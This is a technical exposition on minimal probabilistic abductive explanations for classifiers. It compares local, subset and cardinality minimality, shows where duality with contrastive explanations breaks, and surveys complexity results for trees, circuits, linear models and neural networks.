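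Logicians call the step from "if A, then C" to "if A and B, then C" strengthening the antecedent. It is valid for strict implications, but not for probabilities, because C can be likely given A but unlikely given A and B. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) illustrates this with the statement "Tim can fly", which becomes less plausible when we learn that Tim is sick. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the paper treats this as a strength of probabilistic reasoning, since people using common sense also withdraw conclusions when they learn something new.

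One response is to let the figure for a narrower class override the figure for a broader one, a common pattern described in *Non-Monotonicity in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013). This is sensible for predicting an unknown outcome, but it doesn't help to choose an explanation. The narrowest class contains only the instance itself, where the precision is always 1, so the rule would lead back to the full set of features, whereas a short explanation has to leave some out.

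The omitted features therefore matter more than in the logical case. The bank could leave out home ownership because it lowers the figure, and the customer couldn't tell from the 95% alone. Recalculating the precision with each free feature fixed in turn would reveal any single feature that lowers it. In the three-feature classifier, this check on the empty set would show a fall from 5/8 to 1/2 for every feature. The check can still miss a larger fall that comes from fixing several features together. For example, if a classifier outputs 0 only when x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, the empty set has precision 7/8 at (1,1,1). Fixing either feature 1 or feature 2 lowers this to 3/4, and fixing both lowers it to 1/2.

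## Three meanings of "minimal" once monotonicity is lost

Calling an explanation minimal can mean that no single feature can be removed from it, that no group of features can be removed, or that no other explanation has fewer features. The first two meanings are equivalent for logical explanations. When the precision threshold δ is below 1, however, an explanation can have eleven features, none of which can be removed alone, even though removing ten of them together leaves a valid explanation.

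### The definitions and their order

Let S be a set of fixed features, and write S \ {j} for S without feature j. S is *locally minimal* if

> precision(S) ≥ δ, and precision(S \ {j}) < δ for every feature j in S.

S is *subset-minimal* if

> precision(S) ≥ δ, and precision(R) < δ for every proper subset R of S.

S is a *smallest* explanation if

> precision(S) ≥ δ, and precision(R) < δ for every set R with fewer features than S.

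Izza and colleagues use PAXp for a subset-minimal probabilistic abductive explanation, LmPAXp for a locally minimal one, and MinPAXp for one of minimum size. Arenas and colleagues call a subset-minimal explanation "minimal" and a smallest one "minimum", which are easy to confuse. Bassan and colleagues call a smallest explanation "cardinally minimal". They avoid "local" for a kind of minimality because in explainability it usually means that an explanation concerns a single prediction, which is true of all three kinds.

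A smallest explanation is always subset-minimal, because each of its proper subsets has fewer features. A subset-minimal explanation S is always locally minimal, because each S \ {j} is a proper subset of S. The set of all features meets any threshold, so every prediction has a smallest explanation and therefore has all three kinds.

The definitions differ greatly in how many other sets have to fail. If an explanation uses five of a classifier's 20 features, local minimality requires five other sets to fail, and subset minimality requires 31. For it to be a smallest explanation, all 6,196 sets of at most four features must fail, and most of these include features outside the explanation.

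Neither implication can be reversed. A subset-minimal explanation need not be a smallest one, even at δ = 1. For x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) at (1,1,1), {2,3} is subset-minimal, but {1} is smaller. Once δ is below 1, a locally minimal explanation need not be subset-minimal. For example, if a three-feature classifier outputs 1 when the number of ones is 0, 1 or 3, only the empty set and the full set qualify at (1,1,1) with δ = 5/8. Removing features one at a time therefore stops immediately and returns all three.

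### Eleven features where one is enough

The gap also occurs at thresholds that the empty set does not meet, so it does not disappear if one objects that nobody should choose a threshold like the one in the three-feature example, which the empty set already meets. For example, suppose a classifier on eleven binary features outputs 1 exactly when the eleventh feature is 1 and the first ten do not contain exactly one zero. The instance is all ones, and all 2,048 inputs are equally likely.

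| Fixed features | Precision |
|---|---|
| none | 0.495 |
| feature 11 | 0.990 |
| feature 11 and one other | 0.982 |
| feature 11 and three others | 0.945 |
| feature 11 and six others | 0.75 |
| feature 11 and eight or nine others | 0.5 |
| the first ten, without feature 11 | 0.5 |
| all eleven | 1 |

At δ = 0.99, feature 11 alone is enough, with a precision of 1014/1024. Every set without feature 11, including the empty set, is far below the threshold, because half of its completions have x₁₁ = 0. Of the 2,048 sets of features, only {11} and the full set qualify. The full set is therefore locally minimal, although ten of its eleven features are unnecessary.

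One-at-a-time removal returns all eleven features, whatever order it uses. Trying every group of up to nine features would not help, because {11} can only be reached by removing the first ten features together. Bassan and colleagues consider a procedure that always removes the feature whose removal leaves the highest precision, and prove that it can still miss a subset-minimal explanation. That rule does not favor any feature here, since each of the eleven removals leaves a precision of exactly 1/2.

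Even with a stricter threshold, a locally minimal explanation can be much larger than the smallest one. If we replace the first ten features with 20, the one additional feature has a precision of 0.99998 by itself, but the set of all 21 is still locally minimal. For any threshold strictly between 1/2 and 1, a large enough version of the example has a locally minimal explanation with every feature and a smallest explanation with only one.

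At a high threshold, if the full feature set is locally minimal, any smaller set that also qualifies must leave out several features. Suppose all features are binary, all inputs are equally likely, and the full set is locally minimal at δ = 0.99 while a smaller set R also qualifies. At least one completion of R must be an exception. Otherwise R would have precision 1 and keep it as we fixed more features, so we could remove a feature from the full set without losing precision, which contradicts local minimality. Exceptions make up at most a hundredth of R's completions, so R has at least 100 completions and leaves at least seven features free.

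Examples like this are built to be extreme. In the experiments of Izza and colleagues, locally minimal explanations were rarely anything other than subset-minimal.

### The order of removal

In the logical case, the order in which we remove features can change which explanation we get and how long it is, but every order leads to a subset-minimal one. Izza and colleagues use their decision tree on three features, at the instance (2,3,1) and a threshold of 0.7, to show how order affects the length of a probabilistic explanation.

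| Fixed features | Precision | Meets 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | 1 | yes |
| {1,2} | 0.75 | yes |
| {1,3} | 0.8 | yes |
| {2,3} | 0.75 | yes |
| {1} | 0.6 | no |
| {2} | 0.5625 | no |
| {3} | 0.7 | yes |
| none | 0.55 | no |

(They leave out the empty set. Its precision is 0.55 because 44 of the tree's 80 possible inputs are in the instance's class.)

If the procedure tries the features in the order 3, 2, 1, it drops feature 3 and is left with {1,2}. It can't drop either of these, because {1} and {2} both miss the threshold. In the order 1, 2, 3, it drops feature 1, then feature 2, and ends at {3}. Both orders that begin with feature 3 lead to {1,2}, and the other four lead to {3}. Removing the least harmful feature first also leads to {3}, because the procedure drops feature 2, which leaves a precision of 0.8, and then feature 1.

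Both {1,2} and {3} are subset-minimal, so in this tree a bad order only makes the explanation longer. In other classifiers, the order determines whether the result is subset-minimal. An example is the eleven-feature classifier with a twelfth feature added, so that the output is 1 whenever x₁₂ = 1 and otherwise depends on the first eleven features as before. At the all-ones instance and δ = 0.995, an order that begins with feature 12 removes it and then keeps the other eleven, since freeing any one of them lowers the precision to 0.75. But feature 11 alone has a precision of 0.9951, so the set of eleven is not subset-minimal. Every order that begins with another feature ends with a single feature, either 12 or 11.

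There is a further complication. In the logical case, one pass through the features is enough, because a feature that we could not remove early on can't become removable later. That argument relies on monotonicity. Consider the classifier (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃ at the instance (0,1,1), with δ = 0.7, and try to remove the features in the order 2, 1, 3:

1. Removing feature 2 leaves {1,3}, with precision 1/2, so the procedure keeps feature 2.
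2. Removing feature 1 leaves {2,3}, with precision 1, so it drops feature 1.
3. Removing feature 3 leaves {2}, with precision 1/2, so it keeps feature 3.

The result is {2,3}. But {3} has precision 3/4, so feature 2 can now be removed, and {2,3} is not even locally minimal. Feature 2 seemed necessary because of x₁ = 0, which counts against the prediction and which the procedure dropped one step later.

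Izza and colleagues' pseudocode for finding a locally minimal explanation and their later algorithm for random forests and neural networks both make a single pass over the features. As written, neither guarantees local minimality. Repeating the pass until no feature can be removed fixes this, as in the version by Arenas and colleagues. From here on, "one-at-a-time removal" means this repeated form.

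### Abductive explanations are not always minimal probabilistic ones

An abductive explanation has precision 1, so it is a weak probabilistic explanation at every threshold, but it may not be subset-minimal at thresholds below 1. Subset minimality requires every proper subset to miss the threshold, and a lower threshold is easier to meet. For example, {2,3} is an abductive explanation of x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) at (1,1,1). At δ = 0.75, {2} and {3} each qualify alone, so {2,3} is not even locally minimal.

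Izza and colleagues make this slip when they write that an abductive explanation "is also a PAXp". Their own table contains a counterexample. For the decision tree at (4,4,2) and δ = 0.93, it correctly lists {1,3} as an abductive explanation but not as a PAXp, because feature 3 alone has precision 15/16.

The slip does not affect the next step, which starts one-at-a-time removal from an abductive explanation instead of from all features. This step only requires a starting set that meets the threshold. The result is a weak probabilistic explanation inside the abductive one, and like every weak probabilistic explanation, it contains at least one subset-minimal explanation. Starting from an abductive explanation can also avoid some bad results. For (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃ at (0,1,1), the only abductive explanation is {2,3}, and removal from it leads to {3} whichever feature is tried first. In the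 eleven-feature example, this starting point makes no difference because the only abductive explanation is the full set.

However, some probabilistic explanations are not subsets of any abductive explanation, so this method can never find them. An example is x₁ OR (x₂ AND NOT x₃) at (1,1,1). The only abductive explanation is {1}, since x₂ AND NOT x₃ is false for this instance. But {2} has precision 3/4 and the empty set has 5/8, so {2} is a subset-minimal explanation at δ = 0.75.

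### "Why" and "why not" explanations no longer match

A logical abductive explanation shows why the classifier made its prediction. Its counterpart, a *contrastive explanation*, is a subset-minimal set of features that can change the predicted class when they vary and all other features stay fixed.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves that the abductive explanations of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A *hitting set* of a collection of sets contains at least one element of each, and it is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a hitting set. For x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) at (1,1,1), changing the class requires setting x₁ and at least one of x₂ and x₃ to 0, so the contrastive explanations are {1,2} and {1,3}. Their minimal hitting sets are {1} and {2,3}, which are the two abductive explanations. In the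 example from *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the contrastive explanations are {2} and {3}, and the only abductive explanation is {2,3}.

This duality is the basis of the algorithms that list all explanations of a prediction, according to *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026). Marques-Silva notes as a corollary that a feature occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one.

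The duality fails for precision. Here a set T is contrastive if fixing all features outside T gives a precision below δ, which means that freeing T changes the class with probability greater than 1 − δ. Bassan and colleagues also define probabilistic contrastive explanations, but they require the probability of a change to be at least δ. In the three-feature classifier at δ = 5/8, freeing any one feature lowers the precision to 1/2, so the minimal contrastive sets are {1}, {2} and {3}. Their only minimal hitting set is {1,2,3}, but the only subset-minimal explanation is the empty set.

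The duality also fails in the eleven-feature example. At δ = 0.99, each feature is a minimal contrastive set by itself, so the only hitting set is the full set, but the only subset-minimal explanation is {11}. The corollary about features fails too, because the first ten features occur in contrastive sets but in no subset-minimal explanation.

The proof of the duality shows what goes wrong. It has two halves:

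- Suppose S misses the threshold. Then the set of all features outside S is contrastive, and S has no element in common with it. So any set that hits every contrastive set must meet the threshold.
- Suppose S meets the threshold but has no element in common with some contrastive set T. Then S lies inside the set of all features outside T. If the condition is monotone, that larger set meets the threshold too, which contradicts the definition of T. So any set that meets the threshold must hit every contrastive set.

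The first half still holds for precision because only the second half uses monotonicity. A hitting set of the contrastive sets is therefore always a weak probabilistic explanation, though it may be long. The hitting sets are exactly the sets that still meet the threshold whichever other features we also fix. For (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃ at (0,1,1) and δ = 0.7, the minimal contrastive sets are {2} and {3}, and their minimal hitting set is {2,3}. The shorter explanation {3} is not a hitting set, because its precision falls from 3/4 to 1/2 if we also fix x₁ = 0.

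Izza and colleagues recover the full duality with the alternative condition from their 2021 paper, which limits the probability that an input both agrees with the instance on S and falls into another class. Fixing more features never increases this probability, so the condition is monotone and both halves of the proof hold. In the three-feature classifier with a limit of 1/8, the minimal explanations are the three pairs of features, and so are the minimal contrastive sets. Each collection consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. The condition still has the drawback that it can accept features unrelated to the prediction.

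### Which kind a user should want

The argument for the smallest explanation is that we tolerate exceptions in order to keep explanations short, a motivation that *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) also gives. Subercaseaux and colleagues likewise hold that a customer minds a longer list more than a slightly lower precision, though this is a plausible assumption, not a finding from a user study. If a customer receives eleven reasons when one would have been enough, it helps little to know that no single one of the eleven can be removed.

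But the smallest explanation is often not unique. If a classifier outputs the majority value of 21 binary features and the instance is all ones, any 11 features form a smallest abductive explanation, so there are 352,716 of them. Choosing by size also disregards any precision above the threshold. At δ = 0.75, the sets {1}, {2} and {3} are all smallest explanations of x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃), although {1} has precision 1 and the other two have precision 0.75. Choosing the most precise of the smallest explanations would select {1} here, but it could not select {1,3} over {3} in the decision tree with a threshold of 0.7. A user might reasonably prefer {1,3} there, since the extra feature raises the precision from 0.7 to 0.8.

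*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* describes minimal size as the obvious criterion when there are many explanations, and mentions reporting the influence of all of them as an alternative. Izza and colleagues define this feature attribution as the share of abductive explanations that contain a feature. For x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) at (1,1,1), each feature occurs in one of the two explanations, so its share is 1/2. The shares therefore don't show that feature 1 is sufficient by itself, while features 2 and 3 are sufficient only together.

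A less demanding standard of brevity requires an explanation to be small relative to the average size of a smallest explanation over all instances. Subercaseaux and colleagues attribute this standard to Blanc and colleagues (2021). It suits a user who can accept an explanation somewhat longer than necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that every feature in the explanation is needed.

Subset minimality guarantees that no proper subset of the explanation reaches the stated precision. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) makes a stronger claim for the logical version, that minimality identifies the inputs the model relies on, whereas without it the set of all features would always count as an explanation. This claim does not carry over to explanations based on precision. For x₁ OR (x₂ AND NOT x₃) at (1,1,1), {2} is subset-minimal at δ = 0.75,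 but the output is 1 only because x₁ = 1, and changing feature 2 has no effect while x₁ stays at 1. A subset-minimal probabilistic explanation identifies features that predict the class well, but these need not be the features that produced it.

Local minimality is the easiest of the three for an auditor to check. It takes one calculation per listed feature, to show that the precision falls below δ without that feature, whereas checking subset minimality can require a calculation for every proper subset. But a locally minimal explanation may still be long, and removing several features together may leave the precision at or above δ.

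For a person who only reads the explanation, the smallest one is best if we can find it, preferably the most precise if there are several. We should say "the bank needed all of these facts" only if the explanation is at least subset-minimal, because a reader will take this to mean that no smaller subset of them would have been enough. If a program has established only local minimality, we should say only that no single fact can be left out.

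None of the three definitions guarantees that an explanation's precision stays above the threshold when more features are added. In the earlier loan example, adding the customer's home ownership to the explanation lowered its precision from 95% to 80%. If she wants an explanation that stays above 90% whichever of her other features are added, she needs a hitting set of the contrastive sets. This set may be larger than the smallest explanation, and in the eleven-feature example it contains every feature.

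## How hard minimal probabilistic explanations are to compute

To find a minimal explanation of a prediction, we have to choose among the 2ᵈ subsets of d features and calculate the precision of a given subset. In a decision tree, we can calculate any precision quickly, but choosing the subset is hard. The reverse is true for a linear model under the uniform distribution.

### Three classes of problems

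We call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that we can check in polynomial time. For example, NP contains the question of whether a graph has a clique of size k, meaning k vertices that all have edges to each other. The evidence is a list of those vertices. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for everything in NP. The hardness results below assume that some problems in NP have no efficient algorithm (P ≠ NP), unless we state a different assumption.

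The class PP contains questions about majorities, such as whether a formula is true for at least half of all assignments to its variables. A single assignment is not enough evidence, because the answer depends on how many assignments make the formula true. *NP with a PP oracle*, written NP^PP, contains the questions whose evidence we could check in polynomial time if we could get the answer to any PP question in one step. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

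The problem of deciding whether some set of at most k features has precision at least δ has this two-part form. The set is the evidence, and checking it requires counting completions.

### Boolean circuits: counting and choosing are both hard

A Boolean circuit is a classifier built from the operations AND, OR and NOT. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that for circuits, the question above is NP^PP-complete for every fixed δ with ½ ≤ δ < 1. They exclude δ = 1 because a single exception is then enough to reject a set, so no counting is needed. Izza and colleagues show that for thresholds below 1, even checking one given set is PP-hard.

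The completeness proof starts from E-MAJ-SAT, the standard complete problem for NP^PP. Given a formula and a number k, E-MAJ-SAT asks whether we can choose values for the first k variables so that more than half of the assignments to the remaining variables make the formula true. In an explanation, we choose which features to fix, but their values come from the instance. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore give each of the first k variables a copy. In the instance, every original is 0 and every copy is 1, so fixing the original represents choosing the value 0 and fixing the copy represents choosing 1.

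A random completion may give an original and its copy different values. In that case, the new circuit lets an additional random bit t decide whether to flip the output, which makes the output a fair coin toss. If q is the probability that all copies match their originals and p is the share of true assignments when they do, the new circuit outputs 1 with probability

> ½ + (p − ½) × q.

This is above ½ exactly when q is positive and p is above ½. For example, take the formula (NOT x₁) AND (x₂ OR x₃) with k = 1. If x₁ = 0, the formula is true for 3/4 of the assignments to x₂ and x₃, and if x₁ = 1, it is false for all of them. In the new circuit, fixing the original gives ½ + ¼ × ½ = 5/8, and fixing the copy gives ½ − ½ × ½ = 1/4. Fixing both gives exactly ½, because the original and the copy never match. Later steps in the proof let the set contain any features and replace "more than half"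 with "at least δ".

Requiring only subset minimality doesn't avoid the counting. A subset-minimal explanation is empty exactly when the empty set meets the threshold, so an algorithm that finds such explanations for any δ also reveals whether the empty set's precision is at least δ. We could then calculate that precision exactly with a binary search over δ, running the algorithm about d times.

In practice, an approximate precision is often good enough, and sampling can estimate it. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 random completions are enough to estimate the precision to within 0.01 with 99% probability, however many features there are. Wäldchen and colleagues formalise this approximation with a gap γ. An algorithm must accept sets with precision at least δ and reject sets with precision at most δ − γ, but it may give either answer in between. Checking a set then no longer requires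 a PP oracle.

Choosing the set remains hard even with such a gap. For any α > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest size. With 1,000 features and α = 0.1, this factor is about 501. Simply returning all the features is at most 1,000 times too long, unless the smallest explanation is empty, so there is little room for a useful guarantee. (The theorem concerns growing d, so these figures only illustrate the scale.)

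Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, sketches the reason. The argument starts with a formula and the NP-hard question of whether any assignment makes it true. It replaces each variable with the AND of a block of, say, 20 new features, and sets every feature of the instance to 1. Fixing a whole block makes its variable true, while leaving the block free almost always makes it false, because 20 random bits are all 1 only about once in a million times. An assignment that makes the formula true thus becomes a set of fixed features with precision close to 1.

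The circuit also outputs 1 whenever a long list of additional features are all 1, which puts the instance in class 1 whether or not the formula can be true. If no assignment makes the formula true, an explanation must use the additional features, and leaving one of them free halves the precision. Suppose the blocks contain 1,000 features, there are a million additional features, and δ = 0.9. The smallest explanation then has at most 1,000 features if the formula can be true and exactly a million if it can't. Even a very rough estimate of the size would therefore answer the NP-hard question of whether the formula can be true.

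### Decision trees: the smallest explanation

To calculate a precision in a decision tree with binary features, we add up the contributions of the leaves of class c that the fixed features don't rule out. Under the uniform distribution, a leaf with j free features on its path contributes (1/2)ʲ. For example, the classifier x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) can be written as a tree that tests x₁, then x₂, then x₃. With no features fixed, the leaf for x₁ = 1 contributes 1/2 and the leaf for x₁ = 0, x₂ = x₃ = 1 contributes 1/8, so the precision for class 1 is 5/8.

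The precision of a given set of features can be computed quickly for a decision tree, so deciding whether a tree has an explanation of at most k features is in NP, as Izza and colleagues observed in 2021. They left open whether smallest or subset-minimal explanations can be found efficiently. Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that neither can, unless P = NP.

Finding a smallest explanation is hard at every fixed threshold. Barceló and colleagues had already proved this for δ = 1. To extend the result to a threshold such as 0.4, Arenas and colleagues put a second tree, with its own features, in front of the original one. The second tree passes a random input on to the original with probability 0.4 and otherwise outputs 0. The combined tree's precision is then 0.4 times the original tree's precision, so it reaches 0.4 only if the explanation has no exceptions in the original tree. They choose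 the instance's values so that fixing features of the second tree never increases the share of inputs it passes on.

Binary features complicate the construction because they only let a tree produce probabilities that are multiples of a power of ½. With five features, the closest probability below 0.4 is 12/32 = 0.375. Adding more features makes the error tiny, and a chain of further tests with a very small chance of leading straight to output 1 compensates for the rest.

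Very short explanations can still be found by trying all small sets. With 100 features, about 79 million sets have at most five features, which is manageable for a tree. But the number grows roughly as dᵏ, and the proof by Arenas and colleagues also shows hardness for a class called W[2], which is evidence that k can't be removed from the exponent.

Bounding the number of leaves helps more. Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider showed in *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* (2026) that finding a smallest explanation is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of positive or negative leaves, whichever is smaller. The running time is a fixed power of the tree's size times a factor that depends only on that number. Few leaves help because the effect of fixing a feature depends only on which of the paths to these leaves test it and whether they agree with the instance. With p such paths,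 there are at most 3ᵖ kinds of feature, and features of the same kind are interchangeable.

For trees in general, even approximating the smallest size is hard. Kozachinskiy proves that for any ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell these two cases apart for a tree with n features:

- some set of at most n^ε features has precision at least 1 − ε;
- every set with precision at least ε has at least n − n^ε features.

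With n = 10,000 and ε = ¼, this means either ten features are enough for a precision of 0.75, or even a precision of 0.25 requires at least 9,990 features. Tolerating a small error in the precision doesn't help, because the two cases are far apart in precision and size.

The proof for circuits doesn't work for trees, because we can easily find out whether a tree ever outputs 1 by looking for a leaf labelled 1. Kozachinskiy starts instead from a problem in which a clause is satisfied when exactly one of its k variables is 1. It is NP-hard to distinguish cases where all clauses can be satisfied from cases where at most half can. For a tree that picks a clause at random and tests its variables, the highest precision one can reach is 7/8 in the first case and slightly less in the second. Combining many independent copies of this tree into a larger one, which outputs 1 if enough copies do, widens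 the difference to almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

Repeating the test makes the tree larger. For a problem with M clauses, its size grows like M raised to a multiple of log M, which is faster than any polynomial. The theorem therefore needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that no algorithm solves satisfiability in such "quasi-polynomial" time. Arenas and colleagues also include inapproximability results for trees in the journal version of their paper.

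### From cliques to subset-minimal explanations

At δ = 1, one-at-a-time removal finds a subset-minimal explanation of a tree in polynomial time. The hardness below 1 is therefore more surprising than the hardness of the smallest explanation, and the proof can't start from a known result for δ = 1. Arenas and colleagues use a chain of reductions, in which an efficient algorithm for each problem would solve the one before it:

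> clique → expected number of satisfied clauses → a subset that is at least as precise → a subset-minimal explanation

**From cliques to clauses.** Given a graph with e edges and a clique size k, they create a true-or-false variable for each vertex and initially set all of them to 1. (They first adjust the graph so that k is odd and every vertex has at least k − 1 neighbours.) They then write down three kinds of clause:

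- "NOT x" for each vertex x, repeated as many times as x has neighbours, less (k − 1)/2;
- "x OR NOT y" for each vertex x and each of its neighbours y;
- "x OR y" for each pair of vertices without an edge between them, repeated 4e times.

The question is whether we can free some of the variables, so that they take random values, without lowering the expected number of satisfied clauses. Freeing x satisfies each copy of "NOT x" half of the time, which is a gain, but it puts clauses of the other kinds at risk. Adding up all the effects, the expected number changes by

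> ¼ × Σ (free neighbours of x − (k − 1)) − e × (number of free pairs without an edge),

where the sum runs over the free vertices x. In a clique of size k, each vertex has exactly k − 1 free neighbours and no pair lacks an edge, so the change is zero. A smaller set makes the sum negative. If any free pair lacks an edge, the loss of e outweighs the sum, which can't contribute more than e/2. We can therefore free variables without loss exactly when the graph has a clique of size k.

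For a triangle and k = 3, six of the nine clauses are true when all variables are 1. Freeing one or two vertices lowers the expected number of true clauses to 5.5, and freeing all three brings it back to 6. Removing variables one at a time would stop at the first step, as in the earlier three-feature classifier. A square of four vertices contains no triangle, and freeing all four would lower the expected number by 8, because each of the two missing diagonals lowers it by 4.

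A decision tree can represent the expected number of satisfied clauses as a precision. Its upper levels test new "selector" features, which pick one clause at random, and a small tree below each selector path checks whether that clause is true. As long as the selectors are not fixed, the precision of a set of fixed vertex features is this expected number divided by the total number of clauses. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether a given set has a proper subset that is at least as precise.

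**From the subset question to an explanation.** An explanation algorithm takes a complete instance, which includes values for the selectors, so it might fix them to make the tree reach favourable clauses. To prevent this, Arenas and colleagues replace each selector with two features that have opposite values in the instance. The tree continues to the clauses only if the two features agree. If they disagree, it outputs 1 for one combination and 0 for the other, so these cases balance out when both features are free.

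They then add a branch that puts the instance in class 1 and calculate δ from the finished tree. This δ is very close to the precision of the set in question. An algorithm for subset-minimal explanations returns that set if no proper subset is at least as precise, and a different set otherwise. Its answer therefore decides whether the original graph has a clique of size k.

### The open case of a fixed threshold

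In the proof, δ depends on the tree, so the result rules out an efficient algorithm that works for every combination of tree and threshold, but not one that works for all trees at a fixed threshold such as δ = 0.95. In 2022, Arenas and colleagues left open whether subset-minimal explanations are hard to compute at some fixed threshold, or at every threshold below 1.

The question still appears to be open. The abstract of the journal version lists new results on approximation but none on fixed thresholds. In February 2026, Bassan and colleagues still relied on the 2022 theorem for subset-minimal explanations of trees.

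Adding a front tree was enough to move the threshold for smallest explanations. This method is harder to apply to subset-minimal explanations because the front tree's features are also part of the instance. An algorithm may return any subset-minimal explanation, including one that fixes some of those features and so changes the share of inputs that get past the front tree. The construction would have to make it possible to tell from any such explanation whether a clique exists.

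Until someone settles this, the claim that subset-minimal explanations of decision trees are NP-hard to compute is justified only when δ is part of the input. The theorem doesn't show that the problem is hard for a bank that always uses δ = 0.95.

### Trees whose branches share few features

The trees in the clique proof test the same vertex features below many selector paths. Fixing one feature then helps in some branches and hurts in others, so we can't decide about each branch separately. Arenas and colleagues measure this overlap with the *split number*, which is the largest number of features that any node's subtree shares with the rest of the tree. If the split number is at most some constant, both smallest and subset-minimal explanations can be found in polynomial time.

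The algorithm is a dynamic programme, which solves small subproblems first and combines their results. The simplest case is a tree that tests every feature at only one node, so its split number is 0. For each node u and each size s, the algorithm calculates the highest precision that we can reach within the subtree at u by fixing at most s of its features. There are two options at u:

1. Fix the feature tested at u. Inputs then always follow the instance's branch, so the other s − 1 features should all come from that branch.
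2. Leave it free. Half of the inputs go each way, so the precision is the average of the two branches, and the algorithm tries every way of dividing s between them.

For x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) at (1,1,1), working upwards from the last test gives these values:

| Subtree starting with | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₁ (whole tree) | 5/8 | 1 | 1 |

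At the root with s = 1, leaving x₁ free gives an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4, while fixing it gives 1. The smallest explanation therefore has one feature for any threshold above 5/8, and the algorithm finds {1}.

If branches share a feature, it must be either fixed in all of them or free in all of them. The algorithm therefore keeps a separate value for every combination of fixed and free shared features, which multiplies the work by at most 2ᶜ for a split number of c. A tree with 1,000 nodes, 50 features and a split number of 5 requires about 1.6 million values, compared with roughly 10¹⁵ possible sets of features. The method is less useful for trees that test the same few important features throughout, since their split number can approach the total number of features.

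### Linear models: choosing is easy, counting is hard

Subercaseaux and colleagues note that computing the precision of a set exactly is #P-hard for a linear model, where #P is the class of counting problems that correspond to NP. So no polynomial-time algorithm can find the size of the smallest explanation unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time. The argument with the empty set extends this result to subset-minimal explanations.

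The difficulty comes from weights with many digits. If all weights are small whole numbers, we can keep a table of how many completions produce each possible total and update it one feature at a time. With long numbers, there can be exponentially many different totals. Even then, we can use sampling to check whether a set's precision reaches δ, unless the precision is extremely close to δ. Choosing the features is easy under the uniform distribution, because we can rank them by how strongly they support the prediction.

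### Neural networks and tree ensembles on a dataset

The results for circuits carry over to neural networks, because a neural network of similar size can represent any Boolean circuit. One way to try to make counting easier is to replace the uniform distribution with an empirical distribution, which gives equal weight to each input in a fixed dataset. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a subset-minimal explanation for a neural network or a tree ensemble (a group of trees that vote) remains NP-hard in this setting. However, the averaged version of the problem, which concerns the model as a whole, becomes easy.

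Their proof needs only one data point, the all-zeros input, and the threshold δ = 1. They start with a formula φ that is false when all variables are 1, and build a network that outputs 1 if φ is true or all features are 1. The instance is all ones. To evaluate a set S, they keep the features in S at 1 and set the others to 0, as in the data point. S qualifies if the network outputs 1 for the resulting input. A proper subset of the features qualifies exactly when it corresponds to an assignment that makes φ true, so the full set is subset-minimal only if no such assignment exists.

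The guarantee covers only inputs that combine the instance with the data point, so this is not the logical case even though the threshold is 1. The condition is also not monotone. For example, with three features and φ = x₁ AND NOT x₂, the set {1} qualifies, {1,2} does not, and {1,2,3} does.

Filling in free features from a data point also differs from the paper's own definition of precision, which considers only data points that agree with the instance on S. The all-zeros point agrees with the all-ones instance on no feature, so for any nonempty S there are no data points to count under that definition. The proof therefore shows hardness for the version that fills in free features.

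Some of these problems become much easier with conditional precision, because it depends on the model only through the classes assigned to the data points. If the instance is in the dataset and δ = 1, the condition is monotone again, so removing features one at a time quickly finds a subset-minimal explanation for any model. Finding a smallest explanation is a hitting set problem, because the explanation must include, for each data point in another class, a feature on which that point differs from the instance. This problem is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm finds an explanation whose size is within a factor of about the logarithm of the number of data points of the smallest possible. For thresholds below 1, the proof by Bassan and colleagues doesn't determine whether the problem is hard with conditional precision.

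They also state that no bounded approximation exists for smallest explanations in their setting, even with a single data point. "Bounded" must mean bounded independently of the number of features d, because the set of all d features is at most d times as large as the smallest explanation, provided that explanation is nonempty. Adding many extra features that must all be 1, as in the proof for circuits, makes the gap arbitrarily large.

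### Complexity by model and kind of minimality

Locally minimal explanations are the easiest kind to find, since repeatedly removing one feature at a time needs at most d(d + 1)/2 precision checks. Whether this is efficient depends on how long each check takes. The table lists monotone trees separately because their subset-minimal explanations are easy to find, although Arenas and colleagues note that finding a smallest explanation is already hard for these trees at δ = 1. All rows except the last assume the uniform distribution.

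| Model | Precision of one set | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, δ = 1 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Decision trees, δ below 1 | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard if δ is part of the input; open for fixed δ | NP-hard for every fixed δ; hard to approximate |
| Monotone decision trees | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard at δ = 1; open for other fixed δ |
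| Decision trees with bounded split number | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Linear models | #P-hard | about d² precision checks at most | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Boolean circuits and neural networks, δ below 1 | #P-hard | about d² precision checks at most | #P-hard | NP^PP-complete for fixed δ from ½; hard to approximate |
| Neural networks and tree ensembles, free features filled in from data | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard; no bounded approximation |

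## Cases in which one-at-a-time removal still gives a subset-minimal explanation

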